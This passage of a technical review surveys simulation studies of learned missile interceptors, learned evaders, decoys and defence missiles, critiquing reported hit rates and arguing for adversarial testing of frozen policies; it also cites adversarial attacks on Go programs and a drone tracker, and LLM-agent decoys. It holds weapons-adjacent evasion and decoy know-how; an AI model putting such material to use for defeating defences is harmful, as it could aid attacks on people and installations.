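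The same limits help explain a miss. If the interceptor sensed the turn in time and could have reached every point available to the evader, the policy caused the miss and training might fix it. If the evader was agile enough to get out of reach, even saddle-point play would sometimes have missed. A low hit rate against a very agile target may therefore reflect a low game value, with a policy that is barely exploitable. Studies that report only the hit rate cannot distinguish a low game value from an exploitable policy.

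The largest difference between these experiments and air combat is probably the attacker's access to its opponent. Gleave and colleagues' attackers played 20 million steps against a perfect copy of the victim, and Wang and colleagues' attacker could query KataGo's network on any position. An air force facing a new interceptor sees a limited number of engagements, often with poor records, and may lose an aircraft in each one that goes badly. It might recover wreckage or build an imitation interceptor to train against, but a trick that works on the imitation might not work on the original. Wang and colleagues' ring attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

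That figure is less comforting than it looks, because the researcher who learned the idea behind the attack did far better than the trained attacker. He won more than 90% of his games against a bot he had no special access to, and other people have since used the ring to beat several other leading programs. Go programs built by different teams shared the weakness, perhaps because they learned in similar ways. Interceptors trained with similar algorithms in similar simulators could share weaknesses too, though the Go results don't show that they do. An opponent could also notice, without using reinforcement learning, that interceptors keep missing when the target behaves in a particular way.

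The interceptor's developers have all the access that an outside attacker lacks. They can freeze their own policy, train evaders against it under realistic limits on speed and turning, and report the hit rate against the most successful evader they found, along with the computation used in the search. The result would still be only a lower bound on exploitability, but it would measure performance against opponents trained to beat the interceptor, which a hit rate against evaders written in advance does not.

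## Simulations of evasive targets

Researchers who simulate missile interception usually train only one side. Either the interceptor learns while the target follows a script, or the target learns while the interceptor follows a classical guidance law. A few researchers train both sides, but they simulate slow drones or satellites instead of missiles.

### Learned interceptors against scripted targets

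In a series of studies that began in 2019, most of them from the University of Arizona, researchers test learned interceptors against targets that follow scripted manoeuvres. The simulator picks a pattern of sideways acceleration and randomly varies its strength and timing, and the target flies that pattern whatever the interceptor does. After training, the researchers run thousands of new engagements, some with the same patterns and some with a pattern kept out of training.

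The 2019 study by Gaudet and colleagues used the simplest simulator. An interceptor above the atmosphere met a faster target almost head-on, and passing within 50 cm counted as a hit. The simulator left out gravity and assumed a seeker that tracked perfectly. In training, the target flew bang-bang manoeuvres, accelerating one way and then abruptly the other. The policy steered using only the angles to the target and how fast they changed. The baseline, a more elaborate guidance law related to proportional navigation, received the target's exact position, velocity and acceleration. In 5,000 engagements, the policy hit the target 68% of the time and the baseline 45%.

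The researchers then had the target fly a barrel roll, a corkscrew path that was not in the policy's training. The policy's hit rate fell to 25% and the baseline's to 19%. The target used its full acceleration throughout the barrel roll, whereas the strength of its manoeuvres varied in training. That explains only part of the drop, because the policy still hit 53% of the time against full-strength bang-bang manoeuvres with the largest starting errors. The paper concludes that the guidance law generalises well to new manoeuvres. This is fair only relative to the baseline, and the two hit rates were nearly equal under a looser criterion of 1 m, at 59% and 58%.

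A year later, *Reinforcement Meta-Learning for Interception of Maneuvering Exoatmospheric Targets with Parasitic Attitude Loop* (Gaudet, Furfaro and colleagues, 2020) used a much more detailed simulator. The interceptor could now rotate, its sensors and thrusters lagged, and its centre of mass shifted as it burned fuel. In the "parasitic attitude loop", small sensor errors make the target seem to move when the interceptor rotates. The interceptor steers in response to this false motion, which makes it rotate again.

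In this simulator the policy hit 93% of the time with or without the barrel roll. That doesn't show that the newer policy copes better with surprises, because the barrel roll's strength now varied at random and the policy issued commands 25 times a second instead of ten. The baseline, plain proportional navigation with perfect information and no rotation to deal with, hit 99% of the time, compared with 98% for the policy under the most comparable conditions. So this study supports learning because the policy tolerates imperfect hardware, not because it steers better against evasion.

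The two papers of November 2026 moved the engagement into the upper atmosphere, where the interceptor steers with fins and must pass within 25 cm. Their targets have five scripts between them:

- In a step, the target accelerates steadily to one side.
- In a weave, it swings smoothly from side to side.
- In a jink, it reverses abruptly at irregular moments.
- In a vertical-S, it reverses abruptly on a regular beat.
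- In a frequency-modulated weave, it swings smoothly but keeps changing the rhythm.

In the estimation study by Gaudet and colleagues, the learned part only estimates how the target's acceleration is changing. They trained it on weaves and jinks, held out the other three scripts, and compared it with a standard tracking filter and with a blend of several filters, the usual remedy for manoeuvring targets. In the flight-control study, Gaudet trained on steps, weaves and jinks, held out the other two scripts, and used a conventional autopilot as the baseline. The table gives hit rates for the most fully learned version throughout the series.

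| Study | Target's manoeuvre | Learned | Conventional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, 2019 | Bang-bang (training) | 68% | 45% |
| | Barrel roll, full strength (held out) | 25% | 19% |
| Guidance and control, 2020 | Training mix | 93% | not directly comparable |
| | Barrel roll (held out) | 93% | not reported |
| Target estimation, 2026 | Weave and jink (training) | 62% | 47% |
| | Step (held out) | 72% | 72% |
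| | Vertical-S (held out) | 46% | 31% |
| | Frequency-modulated weave (held out) | 58% | 31% |
| Flight control, 2026 | Step, weave and jink (training) | 92% | 73% |
| | Vertical-S (held out) | 70% | 42% |
| | Frequency-modulated weave (held out) | 92% | 58% |

In the table, the baseline for the estimation study is the blend of filters. The plain filter did worse than the blend on everything except the step, where it beat both the blend and the learned estimator with 83%. This is a small example of the drawback of specialisation, since neither the blend nor the learned estimator was trained or tuned on the step. According to the paper, adding it might have weakened both against harder manoeuvres.

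The flight-control study obtained its hit rates with a simulated interceptor that has noisy measurements of the target's position but its exact relative velocity, an assumption that favours the interceptor. Proportional navigation calculates the rotation of the line of sight from both position and velocity, so an error in velocity causes an error in the steering command. Gaudet says that estimating velocity significantly affects performance in this scenario, and leaves it to the companion paper so that it doesn't affect the comparison of the three autopilots.

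In the estimation study, the interceptor hit 91% of the time against weaves and jinks when it had the exact velocity. When it had to estimate the velocity, its hit rate fell to 40% with the plain filter, 47% with the blend and 62% with the learned estimator. Gaudet's comparison of autopilots may well be valid, but the 92% figure doesn't establish the hit rate of a complete interceptor.

Gaudet and colleagues also separated the effect of the target's evasion from that of sensor noise. The learned estimator hit 100% of the time without noise or evasion, 86% with noise alone, 79% with evasion alone, and 62% with both. Evasion lowered the hit rate more than noise did, even though the target wasn't reacting to anything.

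### What an unseen manoeuvre tests

The held-out scripts closely resemble the ones in training. A vertical-S is a weave with sharp corners, and a frequency-modulated weave is a weave whose frequency varies. A policy that has learned to handle weaves in general should do reasonably well on both, and the results confirm this. A sensible rule of thumb from the 2019 paper is that a policy should do well in a new scenario if the angles the seeker measures, and their rates of change, stay within the ranges met in training.

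A new script is also no more tailored to the interceptor's weaknesses than an old one. The researchers chose the vertical-S because it is a known manoeuvre, not because a search found that it beats this policy. According to the introduction to the estimation study, real targets may vary their acceleration continuously "in response to interceptor behavior". The study's simulated targets don't do this, and neither do those in the 2021 air-to-air study by Gaudet and Furfaro.

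Published hit rates allow a rough estimate of how the systems would do against an evader that knows which tested script works best against each one and flies it. In the estimation study, the hit rate would be 23% for the plain filter, 31% for the blend and 46% for the learned estimator. In the flight-control study, it would be 42% for the conventional autopilot and 70% for the learned one. The learned systems keep their lead, which is evidence in their favour. The step manoeuvre, on which the learned estimator lost its lead, matters little here because an evader with a choice would not fly it. But five scripts cover few of the manoeuvres a target could make, and a search aimed at one system's weak points could change the ranking.

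Even when a target follows a simple scripted weave, the hit rate can depend heavily on how fast it weaves. Gaudet tested three fixed weaving rates. Depending on the rate, the learned autopilot hit 63% to 100% of the time and the conventional one 24% to 100%. The worst rate differed between the two autopilots because each responds to commands at its own speed. Averaging the hit rate over random weaves hides these differences, and an opponent who could work out the worst rate for an interceptor would use it every time.

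This bears on a calculation that appears in both 2026 papers. To express the gain from learning, they work out how many conventional interceptors would match one learned interceptor. If each conventional interceptor misses with probability 0.30, and misses are independent, then n of them all miss with probability 0.30ⁿ. Setting this equal to the learned interceptor's miss probability of 0.05 gives

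n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.30 ≈ 2.5

Interceptors fired at the same target meet the same manoeuvre, so their misses are unlikely to be independent. If two learned interceptors each hit 95% of the time on average and missed independently, both would miss only 0.25% of the time (0.05²). If the target weaves at the rate that holds each one to 63%, both miss about 14% of the time (0.37²), provided that misses are independent once the weave rate is fixed. If the same weakness caused every miss, a second interceptor would not help.

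The targets are also less manoeuvrable than the interceptors, by two to one in the 2019 and 2020 studies and nominally by five to one in the 2026 papers. Both 2026 papers nonetheless call the target highly agile, because its average acceleration in the final moments (51 m/s²) came close to the interceptor's (58 m/s²). The target starts in thinner air and can turn harder as it descends. But these figures are the accelerations the two vehicles actually flew, and the interceptor may have been able to accelerate harder.

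Gaudet tested one stronger target, with its nominal acceleration doubled to 8 g. The learned autopilot's hit rate fell from 95% to 83%, and the conventional autopilot's fell from 70% to 52%. Neither paper tests a target with the same nominal acceleration limit as the interceptor.

### Learned evaders against classical missiles

Since proportional navigation is public, an evader that trains against it needs only a reasonable guess at the missile's speed and turning ability.

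In *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025) trained a simulated fighter aircraft to escape a missile that it detects only 5 to 15 km away. The simulation models the aircraft's aerodynamics in detail but the missile more simply. The missile flies at a constant speed between 800 and 1,400 m/s, can pull 40 to 50 g, and steers by proportional navigation with a navigation constant drawn at random between 3 and 5. The aircraft combines three learned policies, each for a different stage of the engagement.

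The researchers split the starting speeds, distances and directions into intervals and ran 20 random engagements for each combination of intervals. They tested all three evasion methods on the same engagements.

| Evasion method | Missile's guidance | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three-stage learned strategy | Proportional navigation | 80.9% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | Proportional navigation | 34.1% |
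| Steep turn | Proportional navigation | 3.3% |
| Three-stage learned strategy | Augmented proportional navigation, unseen in training | 75.6% |

The augmented law adds a term for the target's acceleration, which leaves the missile with more turning ability in reserve at the end. The evader lost about five percentage points against it. This is the same kind of generalisation test as in the Arizona series, with the roles swapped. The same caution applies, because the new guidance law is similar to the old one and the missile's designers didn't choose it to beat this evader.

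The gap between the methods probably overstates the learned strategy's advantage. Niu and colleagues built both alternatives themselves. They took the earlier method, which another group had designed for a two-dimensional problem, and adapted it to three dimensions. The steep turn simply holds the aircraft in a hard turn, and a trained pilot would presumably do more.

Other choices in the simulation make escape harder or easier than it would be in reality. The simulated missile never slows down, so it is harder to escape than a real one, which loses speed once its motor burns out. But the simulated aircraft knows the missile's relative position and velocity, which a real pilot often doesn't. The results also depend on how "escape" is defined. In one of the published example runs, the researchers counted a closest approach of 20 m as a success, although a missile with an explosive warhead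 can damage an aircraft without touching it.

Many of the escapes probably happened because the missile could not turn hard enough. Averaged over sample engagements, the evader's learned strategy drove the missile to a peak of 44.9 g, close to its limit, compared with 27.5 g for the earlier method and 16.3 g for the steep turn. A learned interceptor with the same airframe would have the same limit. It might do better by anticipating the manoeuvre and turning earlier, or it might have new weaknesses. Niu and colleagues tested only classical guidance, so their escape rate can't be used to predict whether learned interceptors would do better or worse.

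Chinese researchers have proposed the same idea for hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Osborn (2026), in *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, a review for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, discusses a 2022 paper from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The Nanjing researchers argue that existing ways of avoiding interceptors need more information about the interceptor or more onboard computing power than a glide vehicle has. They propose a network, trained by reinforcement learning, that can compute an evasive command quickly in flight. Osborn notes that much of a glide vehicle's manoeuvring is otherwise programmed before launch.

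Osborn describes the method's purpose but gives no success rate and doesn't say how the Nanjing researchers tested it. According to the review, the paper doesn't specify which kinds of interceptor system the vehicle would face, so it is unclear whether the proposal accounts for defences now in development. The review also found no proof that the method has been used in a weapon. Chinese state media said in 2025 that newer missiles were better at penetrating defences, but Osborn treats the resemblance to the method as suggestive at most and allows that such reports may exaggerate.

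Osborn's doubts are reasonable, though one of his reasons is weaker than the others. He argues that an AI system is typically only as good as its database and struggles with anything it hasn't learned. That is truer of recognition software than of a method that generates its own training data, as the Nanjing paper says its method does. The more serious question is whether the simulated interceptors behave like real ones. Osborn raises a related possibility, that an interceptor's guidance system could feed the glide vehicle's network misleading information. A learned evader can also be exploited if the defender knows enough about it.

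### When both sides learn

If the interceptor and the evader both learn, neither can rely on the other to follow a known strategy. *Adaptive Interception in Dynamic Domains* (Akinmolayan, Josyula and Casbeer, 2026) describes work by Bowie State University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory on simulated vehicles that move at a few metres per second. The pursuer combines the heading from a classical intercept calculation with a learned correction.

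The study's headline result comes from a one-on-one test, in which the hybrid pursuer caught 94% of evaders and the classical pursuer caught 24%. This is almost no evidence about the effect of learning, because the hybrid moved at 10 m/s and the classical pursuer at 4 m/s. Evaders moved at up to 5 m/s, so some could outrun the classical pursuer. The classical pursuer's calculations also used a speed of 2.5 m/s for every evader, when the average was 3.2 m/s. Another limitation is that the evaders in this test followed fixed rules.

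The second experiment is more informative. Four pursuers defend two stations against three evaders, which are slightly faster than the pursuers and turn much more sharply. Here both sides learn by self-play. The pursuers train for 100,000 steps against frozen evaders, then the evaders train for 100,000 steps against frozen pursuers, and so on for 5 million steps. The hybrid team kept every evader away from the stations in 78.5% of episodes, against 52.3% for a classical team. (The paper says that it ran 100 evaluation episodes, and no whole number out of 100 gives 78.5%, so it must leave out some step, perhaps averaging over several runs.)

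According to Akinmolayan and colleagues, the evaders learned to split up so that the pursuers had to choose what to cover, and the pursuers responded by guarding zones instead of chasing individuals. The researchers say that training the two sides against each other produced more robust policies than training against fixed opponents would have. They may be right, but they compare their pursuers with classical ones and report no result for a pursuer that learned against fixed evaders. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of self-play from the benefit of learning at all.

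Each block of self-play is a small version of the frozen-opponent test that the Go researchers ran on KataGo. But a block lasts only 100,000 steps, or about 80 full-length episodes, whereas Gleave and colleagues gave their attackers 20 million steps. The paper doesn't report how often the pursuers won at the start and end of each block. A sharp rise in an evader's success in every block would suggest that the pursuers remained easy to exploit, while little change would be mildly reassuring.

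*Satellite Chasers* (Mehlman and Falco, 2024) studies the problem from the evader's side. In the simulation, a satellite has to visit a point about 40 m away and return while two chasers try to block it or collide with it. All three have the same thrust, but the chasers know where everything is, while the evader senses only objects within 10 m.

The evader first learns to avoid stationary obstacles. The researchers then train chasers to stop it, freeze the chasers, and retrain the evader against them. The full method uses two chaser policies, with an extra training term that pushes them to behave differently. For the final test, the researchers used two hand-written chasers that none of the evaders had faced in training, one that tries to collide with the evader and one that tries to block it.

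| How the evader was prepared | Full success | Failed to reach the first goal |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional path planner, no learning | 0% | 100% |
| Stationary obstacles only | 7.3% | 58.7% |
| One learned chaser policy | 26% | 40% |
| Two learned chaser policies | 36.5% | 35.5% |
| Two policies pushed to differ | 48.5% | 29% |

Evaders succeeded more often when they trained against a wider variety of opponents, which is consistent with the argument for population training. The best evader still completed its task less than half the time against two fairly simple scripts, although the task is hard and the chasers had better information.

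Mehlman and Falco's study comes close to properly testing a learned chaser, because it trains an evader specifically against frozen, learned chasers. But it uses those chasers only for training and reports the finished evader's success only against hand-written ones. The learned chasers would also have been easy opponents, because in their own training they had only faced an evader trained on stationary obstacles.

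None of the studies described here freezes a fully trained interceptor, trains an evader against it until the evader stops improving, and reports the hit rate that remains. They therefore don't measure how exploitable a missile-type interceptor is, or even provide a lower bound. Niu and colleagues mention a 2025 project that used adversarial training between two populations to prepare an evading drone for unfamiliar missiles, but that project also aimed to produce a better evader.

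Lack of computing power doesn't seem to be what keeps researchers from training evaders against learned interceptors. Niu and colleagues' policies converged after a total of about 27,000 simulated engagements, including a preparatory stage. Gaudet ran 5,000 engagements for each entry in the flight-control comparisons, or more than 200,000 in all, against scripted targets. An evader might need far more practice against a learned interceptor than against proportional navigation, and a detailed simulator runs more slowly. But the Arizona researchers already have the frozen policies and the simulator, so they would mainly need to replace the target's script with a policy that learns.

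## Simulations of decoys

The simulated interceptors in the studies above always knew which object was the target. A real seeker has to identify the target itself, and decoys are meant to mislead it. Researchers have trained interceptors to cope with a decoy and decoys to draw missiles away, but they do not appear to have combined the two.

### Two ways to mislead a tracker

A decoy can merge with the target. From far away, a seeker can't separate two objects that lie close together. It measures a single source, whose apparent position is an average of the two positions, weighted by how strongly each object shows up:

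aim point = (S_t × x_t + S_d × x_d) / (S_t + S_d)

Here x_t and x_d are the positions of the target and the decoy, and S_t and S_d are the strengths of their signals, such as heat for an infrared seeker. If the decoy is 40 m from the target and its signal is three times as strong, the aim point is 30 m from the target.

Merging ends once the interceptor is close enough to tell the objects apart. A 40 m gap spans about 0.6 degrees from 4 km away and about 6 degrees from 400 m. The tracker then has to select one object, and the decoy works if the tracker selects it. A decoy that starts well clear of the target can work this way from the beginning, and a passing bird or another aircraft can have the same effect by accident.

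A seeker with finer resolution can shorten the time during which target and decoy appear as one object. To avoid choosing the decoy, the interceptor must also find and use some feature that differs between the two, a task engineers call discrimination. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, examined this task for defence against long-range missiles in a classified 2010 report. In the released summary, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the panel wrote that an attacker with enough time, money and expertise can in principle field countermeasures that the defence cannot handle at any reasonable extra cost. It also noted that US interceptors had a good test record, though often in tests that did little to challenge discrimination. The panel was writing about warheads in space, where a light decoy keeps pace with a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow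 it down, so its pessimism applies less directly to aircraft and drones.

### Why better steering cannot repair a wrong track

The interceptor steers towards whatever its seeker is tracking, so in the example above it would pass about 30 m from the target even with perfect steering. Better steering would only make it miss by that distance more consistently.

If the seeker's readings do not distinguish the target from the decoy, no policy can do so either. Suppose an interceptor detects two identical objects, one on the left and one on the right, and either is equally likely to be the target. The policy receives the same observations whichever object is the target, so the interceptor goes left equally often in both cases. It therefore hits the target at most half the time, whether it follows a hand-written rule or a trained network, however much training the network has had.

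Learning can still help somewhat, because the target and the decoy may behave differently. A decoy without an engine slows down, for example, and a policy with memory could learn to use that to tell the two apart. The policy would then handle discrimination as well as steering, and it would need training against simulated decoys that behave like real ones.

A policy could also learn to delay choosing between objects. Suppose two objects are 40 m apart, the interceptor closes at 100 m/s, and it can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s². If it aims halfway between them, it needs two seconds to move 20 m to either side, so it can decide as late as 200 m away. If it aims at one object and then switches, it needs about 2.8 seconds and must decide by 280 m. The extra 80 m could help, but only if the seeker's picture improves over that distance, for example by sharpening quickly near the end.

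*FlyTrap* (2025) describes how a tracking error affects the control of an ordinary camera drone that follows a person at a constant distance. The person carries an umbrella designed to mislead the neural network that tracks them. The drone's distance controller responds correctly to the resulting false measurement, bringing the drone close enough for someone to capture it or make it crash.

### One target and nine decoys

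Discrimination gets harder as decoys multiply, even if the recognition software stays equally good at judging each object. Suppose that an interceptor faces one target and nine decoys, and that its software flags 90% of targets and 10% of decoys. In an average engagement it flags

- 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 targets
- 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 decoys

Half of the software's flags are therefore wrong, although it judges 90% of objects correctly. When targets make up a small share of all objects (a low base rate), even a small error rate on the decoys can produce as many false flags as correct ones. With 99 decoys, the software would flag 9.9 decoys for every 0.9 targets, and only one flag in twelve would be right. For half of its flags to be right again, it would have to cut the share of decoys it wrongly flags from 10% to about 0.9%.

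A single interceptor can chase only one object. Suppose it picks at random among the flagged ones. If the software has flagged the target and k decoys, the interceptor picks the target with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over the possible values of k, and assuming that the software makes independent errors on each decoy, gives

0.9 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.59

This is a little better than half because false flags sometimes occur together, and three in one engagement still use up only one interceptor.

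If the interceptor hits the object it chases 80% of the time, it hits the target in 47% of engagements. Perfect steering would raise that to 59%, and any further improvement would have to come from the recognition software. Halving the false-flag rate to 5%, with no change in the steering, would raise the 47% to 58%.

An opponent who adapts can do much more damage than these averages suggest. The 10% false-flag rate is an average over many kinds of decoy, and the software may flag one kind every time. If an opponent discovers this and releases nine decoys of that kind, the software flags all nine, and the interceptor's chance of picking the target falls to 0.9 × 1/10, or 9%. Average accuracy on a test set of assorted decoys would not reveal this weakness.

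### A learned interceptor against a decoy

*Reinforcement learning-based missile terminal guidance of maneuvering targets with decoys*, by Deng, Huang and colleagues (2023), is the main study of a learned interceptor facing a decoy. In their simulation, a missile with an infrared seeker chases a manoeuvring target that has one infrared decoy. They assume that the missile cannot accurately tell the two apart, so they replace both with a single "virtual target" at the centre of their combined energy, as in the averaging formula above, and train a policy to steer towards it. They also modify a standard training algorithm to make training more efficient.

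The abstract reports that Monte Carlo tests (many simulated engagements with random variations) confirmed that the policy was effective and robust, and that it performed better than other methods. The abstract doesn't name those methods or give hit rates, so it supports only the claim that the policy beat some alternatives under this model of a decoy.

In the model, a decoy acts largely like a target manoeuvre. If a decoy three times as strong as the target drifts away from it at 40 m/s, the virtual target moves away from the real one at 30 m/s, which looks to the interceptor much like a sudden sideways dash. If the decoy cools or drops out of view, the virtual target returns to the real one, and the interceptor has to follow. Recovering from a 60 m error in two seconds would take a sideways acceleration of 30 m/s², about three times gravity, and more if the interceptor had already built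 up sideways speed towards the decoy.

Learned steering could plausibly be better at this than proportional navigation, because the apparent motion follows a pattern that the simulator repeats across engagements. A policy can learn to allow for the return and chase the virtual target less aggressively. But it has the same limitation as the policies trained on scripted weaves. What it learns depends on how the simulated decoy moves and fades, and an opponent can choose decoys that behave differently.

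The virtual target also gives the simulated missile only one thing to follow, so the missile never has to choose between objects and never locks onto a decoy and follows it to the end. In the example with nine decoys, wrong choices accounted for most of the misses. The averaging model can't produce that kind of miss, so a high hit rate under it doesn't show how often the missile would choose correctly.

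### Decoys that learn

Other researchers have trained the decoys and left the missile's guidance fixed. The most detailed of these studies, *Decoys Deployment for Missile Interception* (Bildik, Tsourdos and colleagues, 2024), simulates a ship defending itself with three drones that carry radar jammers. The missile steers by proportional navigation towards the average position of the ship and the drones, weighted by the strength of their radar signals. The simulation is two-dimensional, and the missile does not distinguish the ship from the drones. The researchers counted the decoys as successful if the missile missed the ship by more than 100 m.

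They trained the drones with two algorithms and ran 10,000 engagements, varying the direction of the missile and the side of the ship the drones set out from. The drones succeeded 64% of the time with one algorithm and 69% with the other.

With the first algorithm, success varied from 14% to 100% depending on the combination of directions. Raising the missile's speed from 0.7 to 1.1 times the speed of sound and doubling the drones' top speed made little difference. Success stayed between 63.6% and 69.7% across all 50 combinations of speed and algorithm.

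This is probably mostly because only an error across the line of sight causes a miss. If the drones fly out along the missile's line of approach, the aim point moves towards or away from the missile, which still passes close to the ship. If they fly out across that line, nearly all of the shift in the aim point is sideways.

Bildik and colleagues also report success rates of 81% and 75% for the two algorithms against missiles from any direction, which reverses their ranking. The 81% matches the first algorithm's average from its best starting side, where its success rates against the four missile directions were 42%, 100%, 99% and 82%. The 81% therefore seems to describe the best case, and 64% is the fairer summary.

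The researchers tested the drones' tolerance of sensor noise in only one combination of directions. They describe the drones as performing well at the lower noise levels. Success declined only gently, from 36% with 5% noise to 29% with 25% noise, but the drones failed nearly two times out of three even with 5% noise.

The study doesn't show that learning helped. The decoys clearly had an effect, since an undefended ship would presumably be hit almost every time in this model. But the researchers compared their two training algorithms only with each other, and did not test drones that fly a simple pre-planned route. They trained the drones to reach an assigned point and keep formation, which a conventional autopilot can do, and did not reward them for making the missile miss. The drones learned to coordinate with one another, and any deception came from where the designers sent them.

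*Clustering and Cooperative Guidance of Multiple Decoys for Defending a Naval Platform* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, uses six drones in two groups of three to draw off two missiles, which again use proportional navigation. Drones launched on the same side of the ship did better than drones launched on different sides, as the averaging formula suggests, because two equally strong groups at equal distances on opposite sides leave the average on the ship. A real seeker might not average six drones and a ship in this way.

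*Reinforcement Learning-Based Intelligent Decision-Making for Infrared Decoy Deployment* (Mi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to release an aircraft's infrared decoys against a short-range missile. The simulation includes the movement of the missile, aircraft and decoys, and uses a centroid model, in which the decoys merge with the aircraft. The policy raised the aircraft's survival rate from 58% with conventional release rules to 92%.

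The effect is large, and unlike the ship study, this one includes a comparison with hand-written rules. How much it proves depends on how good those rules were and how the missile steered, which the abstract does not specify. If the missile followed a fixed guidance law, the 92% survival rate applies only to that missile, and the policy might do much worse against one with a different seeker.

Two related studies offer less evidence about survival. Xue, Wang and colleagues, in *An Intelligent Bait Delivery Control Method for Flight Vehicle Evasion* (2024), report that their training method converged 46.3% faster than the standard one, and that the trained network could make a release decision in about 2.5 milliseconds on a small onboard computer. Neither result measures how often the missile misses. *Intelligent decision-making of airborne terminal infrared composite jamming based on DACTM-PPO*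 (2026) combines decoys with a laser that jams the seeker. Its abstract reports better survival, larger miss distances and more efficient use of decoys than preset rules and two other learning methods, but gives no figures.

### Comparing the two sides

Deng and colleagues trained a missile against a decoy that followed a fixed model, while the other groups trained decoys against missiles that did not learn.

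| Study | What learns | Fixed opponent | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Missile guidance | Manoeuvring target with one infrared decoy | Better than other methods |
| Bildik and colleagues | Flight of three decoy drones | Missile under proportional navigation | Missile misses by over 100 m in 64% or 69% of engagements |
| Mi and colleagues | Release of infrared decoys | Simulated short-range missile | Aircraft survives 92% of engagements, against 58% with rules |

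The learning side does well in each study, but these results do not conflict, because each group trained one side against an opponent that could not respond. Each result therefore resembles a training score in the left–right game. Subtracting one study's result from another's would not give an estimate of what would happen if both sides learned.

All three studies also use the merging model, which is convenient because it reduces any number of objects to one point, and reasonable at long range. But none of them simulates the last part of an engagement, when the seeker can see several objects and has to pick one. At that stage, a learned interceptor would need a learned or hand-built way to tell the target from decoys, and an adaptive opponent would have the most freedom to look for mistakes.

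### Leading a robot to a decoy goal

In a more abstract setting, *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) examines how much damage the best possible deception could do to a fixed controller. The controller steers a robot that cannot observe its own position and navigates by sensor readings. A deceiver knows exactly how the robot chooses its actions. Before the robot sets out, the deceiver may swap some readings for others, so that the robot receives, say, reading 3 wherever it should receive reading 1. Each swap uses up part of a fixed budget. The deceiver chooses the swaps to maximise the probability that the robot ends up at a decoy goal.

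To calculate this probability, the researchers combine the robot's true position and the current state of its memory into one situation, q. Write z(q) for the probability of eventually reaching the decoy goal from q. It is 1 if the robot is already there. Otherwise it is the average of the probabilities for the situations that could come next:

z(q) = Σ T(q, q′) × z(q′)

T(q, q′) is the probability of moving from q to q′ in one step, and the sum is over every possible q′. The swapped readings change T because they change which action the robot takes and what it remembers. Solving the equations for all situations together gives the probability from the starting point.

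In the main example, the robot crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Its motors move it in the intended direction 80% of the time. The central cell is hazardous, and the deceiver uses it as the decoy goal. With unaltered readings, the robot reaches its real goal 91.5% of the time and enters the hazard 8.5% of the time. One well-chosen swap makes it turn north instead of continuing east, and it then enters the hazard 72% of the time. Two swaps raise this to 86.1%, and more swaps to at most 86.4%.

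Most of the harm came from one well-placed false reading. A robot that checked each reading against its recent movements might have detected the problem, but this controller stores only enough information to choose its next direction.

Rahmani and colleagues also prove that finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They show that any such method could also solve the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A swap's cost corresponds to an item's weight, and the extra probability of reaching the decoy goal corresponds to the item's value.

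This result offers the robot little protection, because finding the best answer is hard only in the worst case and a deceiver can make do with a good answer to one problem. The example has eight possible readings and therefore fewer than 60 single swaps, so anyone with a copy of the controller could try them all.

The same reasoning covers a trained interceptor in principle, since a frozen network is also a fixed rule with some memory, but the network has far too many possible memory states for an exact calculation. The model also gives the deceiver more power than most real opponents have. The deceiver can swap readings at will, whereas a decoy has to produce each false reading physically, from a position it can reach, and few opponents know an interceptor's controller in full. However, the deceiver fixes its swaps in advance and cannot react to what the robot does.

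### Decoys against an opponent that adapts

None of the studies described here trains decoys against a learned interceptor. The closest relatives come from other fields.

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) studies an adversary that watches several agents and tries to identify the real one using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In the experiments, one real agent moved alongside one or two decoys. Once the researchers put enough weight on deception, the adversary judged a decoy more likely to be the real agent. An aircraft or drone could similarly fly as a decoy would, which the averaging model cannot represent. However, the adversary in this study only chooses which agent to attack based on behaviour and does not have to chase it.

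*AgentSnare* (2026) trains decoys for computer networks to waste the time of AI agents that try to break into websites. Logs of past attacks cannot show how an attacker would have responded to a different decoy, so the researchers simulate the exchange. One copy of a language model plays the attacker, and another proposes several decoys for the same point in the attack. The simulation then samples what the attacker might do next in response to each decoy. The 503 simulated attacks produced 24,807 training decisions.

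The simulated attacker is a ready-made model, so this is also training against a fixed opponent. But the attacker chooses its next step in response to the decoy, so it resembles a learned interceptor more closely than anything in the missile studies does. An interceptor's developers could use the same method for testing. They would pause a simulated engagement, try several decoy releases against the frozen policy, and record which one led to the most misses.

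The developers would first need a better model of the seeker. If the simulated seeker only averages the objects in view, decoys trained against it will learn to exploit the averaging, and the developers will learn little about whether the interceptor can pick out the target at close range.

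## Simulations of targets protected by a defence missile

Unlike a decoy, which draws the interceptor away from the target, a defence missile, or defender, tries to hit the interceptor. Engineers call the contest between the three a three-body engagement. The interceptor has to reach the target without entering the defender's kill radius, the distance within which the defender can destroy it. Many papers call the interceptor the "attacker".

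R. L. Boyell analysed the problem of protecting a target with a defence missile in 1976, for a target that stands still or moves at constant velocity. In 2005 Ilan Rusnak modelled it as a game between two teams, with a lady as the target, a bodyguard as the defender and bandits as the interceptors. Later researchers developed cooperative strategies for the target and the defender, and around 2020 some began to train the players by reinforcement learning.

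### Why a defender makes the interceptor's task harder

An interceptor that swerves to avoid a defender needs time to get back on course. Suppose it can accelerate sideways at 100 m/s², and swerves at full strength for one second to avoid the defender. It is then 50 m off its collision course and moving away from it at 100 m/s. If t seconds remain, it can still hit the target only if

50 + 100t ≤ ½ × 100 × t²

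which requires t to be at least 2.4 seconds. With less time it misses even a target that flies straight. A defender that meets the interceptor close to the target can therefore save the target without hitting anything.

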